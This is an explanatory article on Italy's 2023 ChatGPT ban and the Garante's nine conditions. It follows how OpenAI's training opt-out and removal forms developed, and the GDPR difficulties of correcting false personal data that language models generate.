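# OpenAI's chat-history opt-out and European data controls after Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban

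## Why Italy blocked ChatGPT and what it demanded, March–April 2023

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there the next day and restored it on 28 April, after adding ways for people to object to the use of their data. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the same affair in 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 without ruling on the substance.

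### Two streams of personal data

OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT as a free research preview to collect feedback and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but wrong answers. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

Training a chatbot's language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, using large amounts of text. The first stage, pre-training, uses mostly web pages. OpenAI told the Italian authority that more than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a huge free archive of the web, according to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI also said it could not exclude personal information in advance, because the model needs it to learn how language works. A later stage, fine-tuning, can use people's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation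 models are developed* still lists both public data and user conversations, along with data from partner companies.

Personal data therefore reaches the model in two ways. Users type some of it into ChatGPT, and they can stop if they are worried. The rest comes from the web and may include information about anyone mentioned there, such as a person in a local news story who has never used ChatGPT. That person has no account or settings page and probably doesn't know this is happening.

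Both streams fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied across the EU since 2018. Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable living person, even if it is public or false. The "controller", who decides why and how to use such data, needs at least one of six legal bases. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 6* lists them as consent, necessity for a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests that the person's own interests or rights do not override.

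The legal argument over ChatGPT was about consent, contract and legitimate interest, which give people different degrees of control over their data. Consent is an opt-in, so the company may use the data only if the person agrees, and the person can later withdraw. Contract covers the data use needed to deliver the service and gives people no right to object. Legitimate interest lets the company use data without asking, but people can object under Article 21, so in practice it works as an opt-out. However, they must object on grounds relating to their "particular situation", and the company may continue if it shows compelling legitimate grounds (ISW Legal, *Article 21 Right to object*).

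People also have the right to have inaccurate data corrected (rectification, Article 16) and the right to have their data deleted (erasure, Article 17). These rights are of little use to people who do not know that a company holds their data, so controllers must also tell people what they do with it.

### The leak of 20 March 2023

On Monday 20 March, some people who opened ChatGPT saw the titles of strangers' conversations instead of their own. In *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, OpenAI traced the fault to a bug in open-source software that it used to fetch user information from a cache, a fast temporary store. The server shared a pool of connections to that cache. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the response stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it, even if that request was for a different user. Usually this produced only an error message. But at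 1 a.m. Pacific time OpenAI made a server change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests, and some of the leftover responses happened to look valid.

The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. These details were names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but never full card numbers. Another subscriber could see them only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or visiting the subscription page during those hours, and OpenAI believed that very few people's data had been revealed. It wrote to everyone potentially affected, including 440 people in Italy.

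The Garante learned of the leak from the press and opened an investigation on its own initiative. (OpenAI had notified the Irish authority but not the Italian one, an omission that returned in the 2024 fine.)

### Emergency order no. 112

The Garante normally decides as a board of four. On 30 March its president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued the ChatGPT order alone, under a rule for cases too urgent to wait for a meeting. Such an order lapses unless the board ratifies it promptly, and the board ratified this one on 8 April.

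Garante privacy's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023) rests on four grounds. OpenAI gave no information to users or to the other people whose data it had collected. It had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data and training on it. The processing was inaccurate because ChatGPT's output about people did not always match the facts. OpenAI's terms limited the service to people aged 13 or over, but it did not check ages, which exposed younger children to unsuitable answers. The Garante found breaches of five GDPR articles, which cover general principles, lawfulness, children's consent, notice and data protection by design.

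The leak is not among the order's grounds. The order's text refers only to media reports about how ChatGPT worked. The Garante mentioned the leak in its press release, which Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023) reproduced. The regulator's complaint was mostly about training, although a software fault had drawn its attention.

The order took effect on receipt and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done. It restricted the processing of personal data but did not explicitly ban the service. Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing operations* (2023) relays the Garante's clarification on this point and the maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of annual turnover. The distinction had little practical value because ChatGPT cannot answer a user in Italy without processing their account details and prompts.

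OpenAI blocked access from Italy on Friday 31 March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company deferred to the Italian government, though "we think we are following all privacy laws", according to Data Protection Africa's *Italy*. The order came from the Garante, which is independent of the government. Reuters' *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive* (2023) reported that the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, criticised the ban that weekend. The block met only half of the order. It cut off new data from users in Italy, but the same model still answered questions from everywhere else, including questions about people in Italy.

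### Was the order justified?

Lawyers first criticized the order's reasoning. The day after it was issued, Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, called it poorly reasoned and said it missed the fundamental questions about AI under the GDPR. That criticism is hard to dispute on the second ground, the lawfulness of training a model on personal data. The issue matters to every company that builds a model, yet Stanzione dealt with it in a sentence. Data Protection Report's *Italian Garante bans Chat GPT from processing personal data* (2023) pointed out that he took no view on whether legitimate interest could support training and did not distinguish between using personal data to build a model and entering them into a finished one.

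The Garante's first ground, that OpenAI gave "no information", was right for non-users but exaggerated for users. OpenAI had a privacy policy, which it had updated on 14 March. The Garante later said the policy was only in English, was hard to find, and did not mention non-users.

Stanzione invoked the urgency rule without saying what made the case urgent. ChatGPT had been open to the public for four months, and OpenAI had found and fixed the bug on the same day, ten days before the order. The most likely reason for the urgency is that ChatGPT had no age check. Clifford Chance reports that the Garante gave this a pivotal role, and Stanzione cited it when he extended the restriction to everyone in Italy. Still, a danger to children under 13 does not obviously call for halting the processing of adults' data.

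In *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, Pollicino and De Gregorio (2023) objected to the ban on grounds of proportionality. They argued that Stanzione had not weighed competing interests, such as users' freedom to access the service, and that talking to OpenAI first might have made the ban unnecessary. They also cited reports of a 400% surge in Italian downloads of VPNs, software that can disguise a user's location, and worried that national authorities acting separately would fragment European law.

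Italy could act separately because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. Under the one-stop-shop rule, a company with an EU establishment answers mainly to the authority of the country where its main establishment is. That rule covered OpenAI only from 15 February 2024 (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*). Until then, any national authority could act against it. The Garante had already issued a similar order in February 2023 against Replika, a "virtual friend" chatbot.

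The Italian jurist Vitalba Azzollini was among those who defended the order. In *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, Azzollini (2023) argued that an authority has no choice about applying the law; it must protect people's rights first and can hold a dialogue afterwards. She also inferred that if OpenAI had to shut out a whole country, it probably could not isolate particular people's data, and so could not correct or delete one person's data on request, which the GDPR requires it to do. The block is weak evidence for this, since refusing access is the obvious way to stop collecting what Italians type. Her claim is better supported for data already used in training, because within a week the Garante itself accepted that correction might be technically impossible.

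Clifford Chance defended the block on more practical grounds, arguing that stopping the processing first and investigating later had proved an effective way to get companies talking. The timeline is consistent with that: OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, its managers met the board by video on 5 April, two letters followed, and by 11 April the Garante had set its terms. It is impossible to know whether an enquiry without a block in March would have worked as fast, because the Garante did not try one.

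### The nine conditions of 11 April

Decision no. 114, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), sets out the terms. The Garante committed to suspending the March order once OpenAI met the first seven conditions, but its investigation would continue regardless.

| No. | What OpenAI had to do | Whom it concerned | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a notice explaining how it processes data for training, the logic behind the service, and people's rights | Users and non-users | 30 April 2023 |
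| 2 | Provide an online tool for objecting to the use of personal data obtained from third parties, both for training and for providing the service | Users and non-users, at least those connecting from Italy | 30 April 2023 |
| 3 | Provide an online tool for having inaccurate personal data in generated content corrected or, where that is technically impossible, for having the data erased | Users and non-users, at least those connecting from Italy | 30 April 2023 |
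| 4 | Link to the user notice before sign-up, and show it to existing users on their first return | Users connecting from Italy | 30 April 2023 |
| 5 | Stop relying on contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest | Users | 30 April 2023 |
| 6 | If it chooses legitimate interest, provide an easily accessible tool for objecting to training on data from use of the service | Users, at least those connecting from Italy | 30 April 2023 |
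| 7 | Ask for users' age at first access and turn away those who declare themselves under 18 | Users connecting from Italy | 30 April 2023 |
| 8 | Submit a plan for real age verification, to keep out children under 13 and older minors without parental consent | Minors | Plan by 31 May 2023; start by 30 September 2023 |
| 9 | Run a non-promotional campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | The general public | 15 May 2023 |

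Conditions 2 and 6 impose separate duties for the two streams of data. Condition 2 covers data OpenAI got from elsewhere, mainly the web, and protects people whether or not they use ChatGPT. Condition 6 covers only data that users enter themselves. A ChatGPT user who also appears in news articles would need both tools to object to the use of both kinds of data. Condition 9 was meant to give non-users a reason to look for their tool on OpenAI's website.

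The GDPR treats correction and erasure as separate rights, but in condition 3 the Garante made a concession and accepted erasure wherever the state of the art did not allow correction. A language model generates text from patterns spread across its parameters, not from a file on each person that an engineer could amend, so a mistake fixed in one answer can come back in the next. If ChatGPT invents a crime about someone, erasure might leave it giving no information about that person instead of accurate information. The Garante also did not specify whether OpenAI had to erase the data from the training text, the model or only the answers. In condition 9 it then told OpenAI to advertise a tool with which everyone could obtain erasure, without mentioning that correction should be tried first.

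Condition 5 ruled out contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, apparently because the GDPR requires such processing to be necessary for the contract, and OpenAI can answer a user's question without using the conversation to improve a later model. The Garante let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interest under the principle of accountability, which requires a controller to be able to justify its own decisions. In its press release of the next day, Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), the authority reserved the power to review that choice, so it had not found legitimate interest lawful by allowing OpenAI to pick it. Condition 5 also applied only to users' data. In March Stanzione had found no legal basis for any of the training, including training on web text, yet in April the Garante did not require OpenAI to name one for the web text. It demanded only a tool for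 objecting, and since the right to object does not exist under consent or contract, that demand makes most sense if the Garante already had legitimate interest in mind.

If OpenAI had relied on consent, users would have had to opt in before it could train on their conversations. It chose legitimate interest instead, so condition 6 applied and it had to let users opt out.

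## The setting to turn off chat history and training

OpenAI offered ways to opt out of training before the Garante demanded one. In its defence, which the Garante summarised in its November 2024 decision, the company said that users could opt out through its support team from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. It added an online form in February 2023. OpenAI also used a pop-up to warn new users that its AI trainers might review their conversations, and to ask them not to enter sensitive information.

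OpenAI attached the form to its correspondence with the Garante in April 2023, which confirms that the form existed. The only evidence for the support route is the company's own statement. BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade*, an article on a technology news site, contradicts that statement, saying that at launch nobody could keep their prompts out of training. The writer may have missed an opt-out that people had to know to ask for. At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI told the Garante that it had received no complaints or requests to exercise data rights between November 2022 and March 2023, and presumed from this that users had suffered no harm. The lack of requests is at least as good a sign that few people had found the opt-out, unless OpenAI did not count opt-outs as such requests.

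### The switch of 25 April 2023

On 25 April 2023 OpenAI moved the choice of whether it could train on a user's chats into ChatGPT's settings, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023). The new switch, "Chat History & Training", was on by default, and OpenAI rolled it out to all users worldwide.

Chats that a user started while chat history was off were not used for training and did not appear in the sidebar of past conversations. OpenAI said it would keep these chats for 30 days, review them only when it needed to check for abuse, and then permanently delete them. In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced an export option that emails users a file of their conversations and other data, and promised a business subscription that would exclude customers' chats from training by default.

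It is hard to say how much of this was due to Italy. OpenAI did not mention the ban in its announcement and described the switch as an easier alternative to the existing opt-out process. Three days later, the company reported to the Garante on condition 6, which required an easily accessible way to object to training on chats. It cited a form linked from its terms, privacy policy and help pages, not the switch. If this was the February form, OpenAI could have claimed to meet condition 6 without building anything.

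The timing, however, suggests that the ban played a part. The switch appeared two weeks after the Garante set its terms and five days before the deadline, and it is much closer to "easily accessible" than a form is. BGR credits pressure from regulators. Most likely the ban sped up a feature that OpenAI also had commercial reasons to build, since it was preparing to sell a business version partly on the promise not to train on customers' data.

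### What switching off does to old and new chats

The switch covered only conversations started while it was off. If a user in Milan turned it off on 1 May 2023, soon after ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI could still train on her chats from January, and it kept them on its servers. A chat she started on 2 May stayed out of training, never appeared in her sidebar, and was due for deletion around the start of June. OpenAI's wording did not settle what would happen if she then added a message to a January chat.

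To withdraw the January chats, she would have to delete them. OpenAI says it removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep them for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. OpenAI de-identifies chats before training on them, so it may keep a chat it has already prepared for training even after she deletes it.

Turning off chat history affects only what goes into later training. If OpenAI had already fine-tuned a model on her January chats, neither turning off chat history nor deleting the chats would change that model, because its parameters hold no separate record of them to remove. The sure way to remove their influence is to retrain from a version of the model that predates them.

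### Losing the history, until April 2024

The 2023 setting turned off chat history and training together, so anyone who wanted to return to a half-finished draft or a series of language lessons had to leave training on. BGR's writer called this "a pretty terrible implementation", and it is hard to see a technical need for it, since storing a chat for the user to reread does not require adding it to a training set.

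OpenAI also had a less prominent opt-out that, unlike this setting, let users keep their chat history. In early November 2023, the same writer had to hunt for the option, but used it to ask OpenAI to stop training on his or her data and kept the history.

On 30 April 2024 OpenAI announced on X that free and Plus users could keep their chat history even if they opted out of training. The change came to the web first and to mobile later, and users who had already opted out stayed opted out. OpenAI also renamed the setting "Improve the model for everyone", which does not refer to chats or training and makes opting out sound a little selfish. Later that year the Garante criticised similar language in OpenAI's March 2023 privacy policy. It found that a general reference to improving the service did not make clear to users that OpenAI would train a generative model on what they typed.

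In February 2024, OpenAI introduced temporary chats, which stay out of the history, the memory and training, along with a memory feature that carries details about a user from one conversation to the next (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). Memory created another store of personal data to manage. OpenAI may train on memories unless the user opts out, and deleting a chat does not delete the memories that ChatGPT drew from it.

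### The controls in 2026

The renamed switch still exists in late 2026 and is still on by default for personal accounts. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that a signed-in user's choice applies across web and mobile, while a signed-out user's choice applies only in the browser where they made it. Users can also still submit a request, as before, through an option called "do not train on my content" in OpenAI's privacy portal. The table shows what the switch covers.

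| Content | Switch on | Switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats on a personal account | OpenAI may train on them | OpenAI does not train on new chats |
| Temporary chats | No training; OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days | The same |
| A chat in which the user rates an answer | OpenAI may train on it | OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation |
| Sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work | OpenAI may train on them | OpenAI may still train on them |
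| Sharing of voice data | A separate control applies | A separate control applies |
| Additional context from environments in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | A separate setting applies | A separate setting applies |
| Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, and the interface for developers (API) | No training unless the organisation agrees | Not applicable |

The exception for ratings is the easiest to trigger by accident. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that a thumbs up or thumbs down may release the entire conversation for training, even after an opt-out. Someone who discusses an illness at length and then gives one poor answer a thumbs down may not realise that the rating covers the whole conversation. Under the Daybreak exception, OpenAI deliberately overrides the user's opt-out so that it can strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse.

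Authorised OpenAI staff and contractors may still read chats after a user opts out, to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support and handle legal matters. Opting out only removes their permission to read chats to improve the models.

### Opt-out or consent?

The opt-out assumes that OpenAI may train on people's chats until they object. OpenAI relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis for training on personal data. When the Garante brought formal charges in January 2024, it complained that OpenAI had not shown why it could do without consent and had repeatedly pointed to opt-outs instead. OpenAI replied that the Garante had let it choose between the two legal bases and had never asked it to rule out consent. It added that consent for training was hard to obtain in practice and that guidance from regulators supported legitimate interest. The Garante fined OpenAI partly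 for not documenting any legal basis in time. It did not decide whether legitimate interest was suitable, and passed that question to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

Asking for consent is difficult for text from the web, because OpenAI usually cannot contact the people the text is about. That difficulty is a weak argument against asking for consent to use chats, since OpenAI already shows new users a pop-up about the review of their conversations and could add a question to it. OpenAI also already uses an opt-in for business customers. A better argument for an opt-out is that people who volunteer their chats may be few and unlike other users, so a model tuned on their conversations might serve everyone else less well. This gives OpenAI a reason to want the data, but that reason still has to outweigh the interests of the people who typed the chats.

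OpenAI's case therefore depends heavily on its safeguards. It told the Garante that, before training, it separates conversations from accounts, filters out personal identifiers, and has human reviewers confirm that labelled datasets contain no requests with identifiable or sensitive information. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes a newer tool, Privacy Filter, which uses language models to find and mask details such as names and phone numbers.

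These steps reduce the risk, but a story can identify someone without naming them, for example if it concerns the only surgeon in a small town. OpenAI told the Garante that by "de-identified" it meant information that was not fully anonymous and was still personal data. Human review also means more people read the chats.

The campaign group Privacy International rejects the whole arrangement. Its *PI submission to EDPB on AI models* argues that companies have trained AI models without an adequate legal basis and that the models cannot uphold people's GDPR rights. The group doubts that filters are adequate and objects to reliance on opt-outs. It sees a particular problem with general-purpose models, because a company relying on legitimate interest has to say what the interest is, which is harder when the model can do almost anything.

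The submission went to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree on common readings of the GDPR. The DPC had asked the board for guidance in September 2024, and the answer, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), came that December. The board did not require consent. It said that the GDPR does not rank the legal bases, and that a company relying on legitimate interest must pass a test in three steps:

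1. The interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real. The EDPB gives the development of a conversational agent to assist users as an example, which helps OpenAI against Privacy International's point about general-purpose models.
2. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the same end. Here OpenAI would have to explain why chats from volunteers and from its own paid trainers are not enough.
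3. People's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest. This depends partly on what they can reasonably expect. Users deal with OpenAI directly and see its notices, so training on their chats is easier to defend on this point than training on web text about strangers.

If the balance seems to go against the company, it can add measures that reduce the effect on people. Two law firms' summaries, Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* and CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, list an opt-out offered from the outset among the board's examples, and Slaughter and May specify that it should be unconditional. The board also warned companies not to count measures the law already requires. The GDPR already lets people object for reasons connected with their situation, so an opt-out counts only if it goes further, for instance by not asking for reasons.

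Users don't have to give a reason to turn off training in ChatGPT. But between April 2023 and April 2024, doing so also meant giving up their chat history, so the opt-out was hardly unconditional. The present version fits the European Data Protection Board's description much better, although a user who discovers it after six months still cannot use it to withdraw their earlier chats. The board left data protection authorities to make such judgements case by case.

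It also rejected the idea that a trained model never contains personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. This standard could matter more than the opt-out setting to someone who opted out late. If a model fails it, running the model may itself involve processing data from old chats, and a lack of legal basis for the training could affect whether the company may lawfully use the model.

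There seems to be no public figure for how many people opt out. The closest is from a New York copyright case, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, in which Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) noted OpenAI's statement that it had not retained a "fraction" of Free, Plus and Pro conversations. OpenAI did not say how large the fraction was, and it concerns deletion, which people may choose for reasons unrelated to training.

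### The 2025 order to keep deleted chats

The New York case also tested OpenAI's promise to delete chats. The New York Times and other news publishers accuse the company of infringing their copyright, partly by letting people use ChatGPT to read articles without paying. They wanted OpenAI to preserve users' chats as evidence, including those users had deleted. In January 2025 Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all chats, but she asked whether it could keep deleted chats separate or anonymise them.

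On 13 May, the day after the publishers renewed their request, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. She noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would take such steps without an order. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap (2025), said the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most users of the API, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that the order also covered temporary chats.

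The order initially covered European users, so from May to late September 2025 they could not count on deleted chats being erased within 30 days. Asked whether this violated the GDPR, Lightcap did not answer directly, writing that OpenAI had to follow the law and that the publishers' demand did not meet OpenAI's privacy standards. The order did not affect users' choices about training. OpenAI stored the preserved chats separately, and only a small legal and security team could access them, for legal purposes.

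Wang was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete their chats. In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had no evidence for this and could sample the tens of billions of conversations it already kept. It also argued that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted preserved was irrelevant to their claims. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He called the concern about deletion a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

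OpenAI was right that the publishers' theory was speculative. But a sample of retained chats cannot show whether the deleted ones were different. Wang therefore had a reason to have some of the deleted chats kept, though it hardly required keeping everyone's for months.

In April 2023 OpenAI promised to delete chats permanently after 30 days and mentioned no exception for legal demands, but its help pages now include one. A court can order a company to keep any chat it still holds, even if the company has promised to delete it. Businesses with "zero data retention" agreements were the safest customers because OpenAI never stored their prompts and answers, so it had nothing to preserve.

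The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended that duty as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except chats from requests originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The exception depends on where the request came from, so it does not cover chats that an Italian user sent from New York. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains, many of them news sites, wherever the users are.

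On 22 October Lightcap confirmed that OpenAI was still storing some user data from April to September 2025. The agreement ended the company's obligation to keep the European chats but set no deadline for deleting them.

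## ChatGPT's return to Italy and the forms for objection and removal

On 28 April 2023, two days before the deadline, OpenAI told the Garante in a letter that it had met the first seven conditions, and it reopened ChatGPT in Italy the same day. The Garante's decision of November 2024 describes the letter's contents. The Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

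| Condition | What OpenAI reported on 28 April 2023 |
|---|---|
| 1. Notice about training | It had published a policy on training in the privacy and help sections of its website |
| 2. Tool for objecting to the use of data from third parties | It had added an online form for objection and erasure, alongside a dedicated email address |
| 3. Tool for correction or, failing that, erasure | It was still researching correction; meanwhile people could use the same form or write an email |
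| 4. Notice before sign-up and on return | It had put links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages, and would show returning users a window with links |
| 5. New legal basis for training on users' data | It had chosen legitimate interest |
| 6. Tool for objecting to training on chats | It had linked an opt-out form for users from its terms, privacy policy and help pages |
| 7. Age gate | New users had to enter a date of birth and existing users had to confirm their age; it refused children under 13, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent agreed |

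Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) noted that the new information page covered both users and non-users. In *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*, Chan (2023) reported that OpenAI's announcement linked to English-language pages and that a spokeswoman did not immediately reply when asked about Italian ones.

Two of OpenAI's responses did not formally meet the Garante's demands. The Garante had asked OpenAI to turn away everyone who declared an age under 18, but OpenAI admitted teenagers who said they had a parent's consent. A ten-year-old could also get in by entering a false date of birth. OpenAI also had no working method of correction and offered only an address where people could send requests.

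The Garante let the service return anyway. In a statement carried in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT*, it noted the additional information and the accessible ways for users and non-users to exercise their rights. It also said it "acknowledges the steps forward", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023), and that its inquiry would continue, partly through a taskforce the EDPB had set up on 13 April. It still required OpenAI to run an information campaign and introduce a real age check, and nobody had yet decided whether legitimate interest could justify the training.

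On 29 September 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that an outside company, Yoti, would check the ages of users in Italy. After a short trial, users could choose between a selfie from which Yoti estimated their age, a scan of an identity document, and a 30-pence card authorisation. Yoti passed only a session number and the result to OpenAI.

### A way for non-users to object

The objection form is the April 2023 addition that most clearly resulted from the ban. At the April 2024 hearing, OpenAI confirmed that people who did not use ChatGPT initially had no way to opt out, and that it created one after the Garante intervened. The ban's influence on the chat-history switch is less clear, because OpenAI already had an opt-out and a commercial reason to improve it.

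In its letter OpenAI described the form as a tool for European users. Three weeks later it told the Garante that the form was open to anyone who opposed the use of their data for training. By April 2024 the form let people object to processing or ask OpenAI to remove their data from its models or products, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*. The article presents the form as a recent addition, so OpenAI may have replaced the 2023 version. OpenAI said it would verify each request and weigh privacy against public interests such as access to information. It said it might not process incomplete forms and warned that "submitting a request does not guarantee that information about you will be removed".

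At the hearing OpenAI also explained that a dedicated team reviewed the reasons a person gave for a request and balanced them against other people's rights. If the team agreed to the request, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from giving out the data in conversations and removed the data from the text used to train future models.

Suppose a nurse in Bologna who has never used ChatGPT finds that its answers mention her bankruptcy fifteen years ago, which a local newspaper reported. If OpenAI accepts her removal request, ChatGPT should stop mentioning the bankruptcy, and OpenAI should leave it out of the text used to train the next model. The current model keeps whatever it learned from the article. OpenAI also has to keep enough information about her to recognise the story when it reappears and to distinguish her from other people with the same name.

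OpenAI also told the Garante that website owners can block GPTBot, the crawler it uses to collect web pages, by naming it in a file on their site. Common Crawl offers a similar option. This helps the newspaper if it wants to keep its articles out of training, but the nurse has no say in whether a site blocks the crawler. Blocking also does not remove pages the crawler has already copied.

### Why a false statement is hard to correct

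In October 2023 the Garante asked how OpenAI corrected false information about people. OpenAI replied in November that it tried to fix such mistakes where possible, for example by fine-tuning the model. If that was not enough, it said, it kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers altogether.

OpenAI repeated at the hearing that its model is not a database, so it has no record of a person's date of birth to correct, as a bank would. When someone asks for a person's birthday, the model produces a date because dates usually follow that kind of question. The right date will probably come out if it appeared often in the training text. If it appeared rarely or never, the model may still produce a date that looks just as convincing.

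Fine-tuning a model on examples that contain the right birth date can make it more likely to give that date. But the correction may work for one phrasing of the question and fail for another, and OpenAI has to check it again whenever it releases a new model, so correcting a single date takes a lot of work.

Suppression is easier, and OpenAI can do it in two ways. It can train the model to refuse requests for the information. OpenAI's *Consumer privacy* says the company does this for private details such as addresses, and OpenAI told the Garante that it made an exception for public figures. It can also use separate software to filter out the information before it reaches the user, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

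Erasure also works poorly for invented facts. OpenAI can filter the article about the nurse's bankruptcy out of future training, but if ChatGPT makes up a conviction, there may be no page that mentions it and so nothing to remove. The next model could make up the same conviction or a different one. Only the block on answers offers any protection against this kind of error.

OpenAI had a weaker answer for news stories that someone wanted corrected. It said it handled their accuracy by telling users that each model's data stop at a certain date, and that it was considering partnerships with publishers to bring in current news. Readers may realize from a cut-off date that a story is old, but they can't learn from it that, for example, someone accused in the story was later acquitted.

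### Max Schrems's date of birth

On 29 April 2024 noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer and activist Max Schrems, complained about OpenAI to Austria's data protection authority. ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure the group did not name. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports that Schrems confirmed he was the complainant.

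He had asked OpenAI to correct the date or delete it, but OpenAI refused. According to The Decoder, the company said it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers containing his name, but this would also block everything else about him.

That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to the Garante in November 2023 that when correction failed, it excluded the person's information from the output. OpenAI neither corrected Schrems's birthday nor excluded his information. Its reason has some force, since he is well known for his legal battles with technology companies and people have good reason to ask about them. But no one benefits from reading the wrong birthday. OpenAI seems to have had no tool for suppressing one false detail while leaving the true ones in place.

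Schrems also asked for access to his data, another GDPR right, and noyb says the response was inadequate. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik also asked OpenAI what data it held on him and how it had obtained and used them, after ChatGPT attributed works to him that he did not write. He corresponded with the company for three months and, by his account, never got a comprehensible answer. Access matters because people have to find an error before they can ask for it to be corrected. With a chatbot, they can only keep asking questions about themselves, and another user may get a different answer.

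Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argued that a system that cannot produce accurate and transparent results cannot be used to generate data about individuals. Taken literally, her argument would stop chatbots from saying anything about living people, because OpenAI maintains that no language model can be accurate all the time. The GDPR is less absolute. It requires personal data to be accurate and controllers to take every *reasonable* step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, given the purpose for which they use the data. noyb argues more persuasively that OpenAI cannot decide a step is unreasonable just because it built a product that makes the step difficult.

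No authority has yet decided Schrems's case. The Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that it did not have sole jurisdiction, and in January 2025 the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at the DPC. It was still pending about 19 months after filing, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

In 2025 noyb brought another complaint, in Norway, over ChatGPT's false story that a man was a murderer. OpenAI's standard defence, that it warns users about inaccurate answers, is much less convincing here than for a wrong birthday, because the man's neighbours could read the warning and still not know that the story is false.

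### Is suppression erasure?

The EDPB's taskforce looked at the warnings in its report of May 2024. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* stresses that the report's findings were "preliminary views", covering investigations between November 2022 and February 2024. The taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a model and not necessarily to provide accurate information, but thought users were likely to take ChatGPT's answers as accurate anyway. OpenAI therefore had to explain that the model works on probabilities and has limited reliability. Such explanations help people avoid misreading the output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

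The Garante cited the report when it addressed its own accuracy charge against OpenAI in November 2024. OpenAI's defense included a November 2023 study that found its models hallucinated less than their main competitors. The Garante replied that the question was far from resolved. Because OpenAI was still changing its accuracy measures, the Garante classed the alleged breach as continuing and sent the file to the DPC.

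That left open whether OpenAI erases anything when it suppresses an answer. OpenAI's case rests on the claim that the model is not a database. At the hearing it went further and said that data should count as "dematerialised" once they have been tokenised for training, which means splitting text into short pieces and giving each piece a number. This argument is poor because anyone with the list of pieces can turn the numbers back into the original text.

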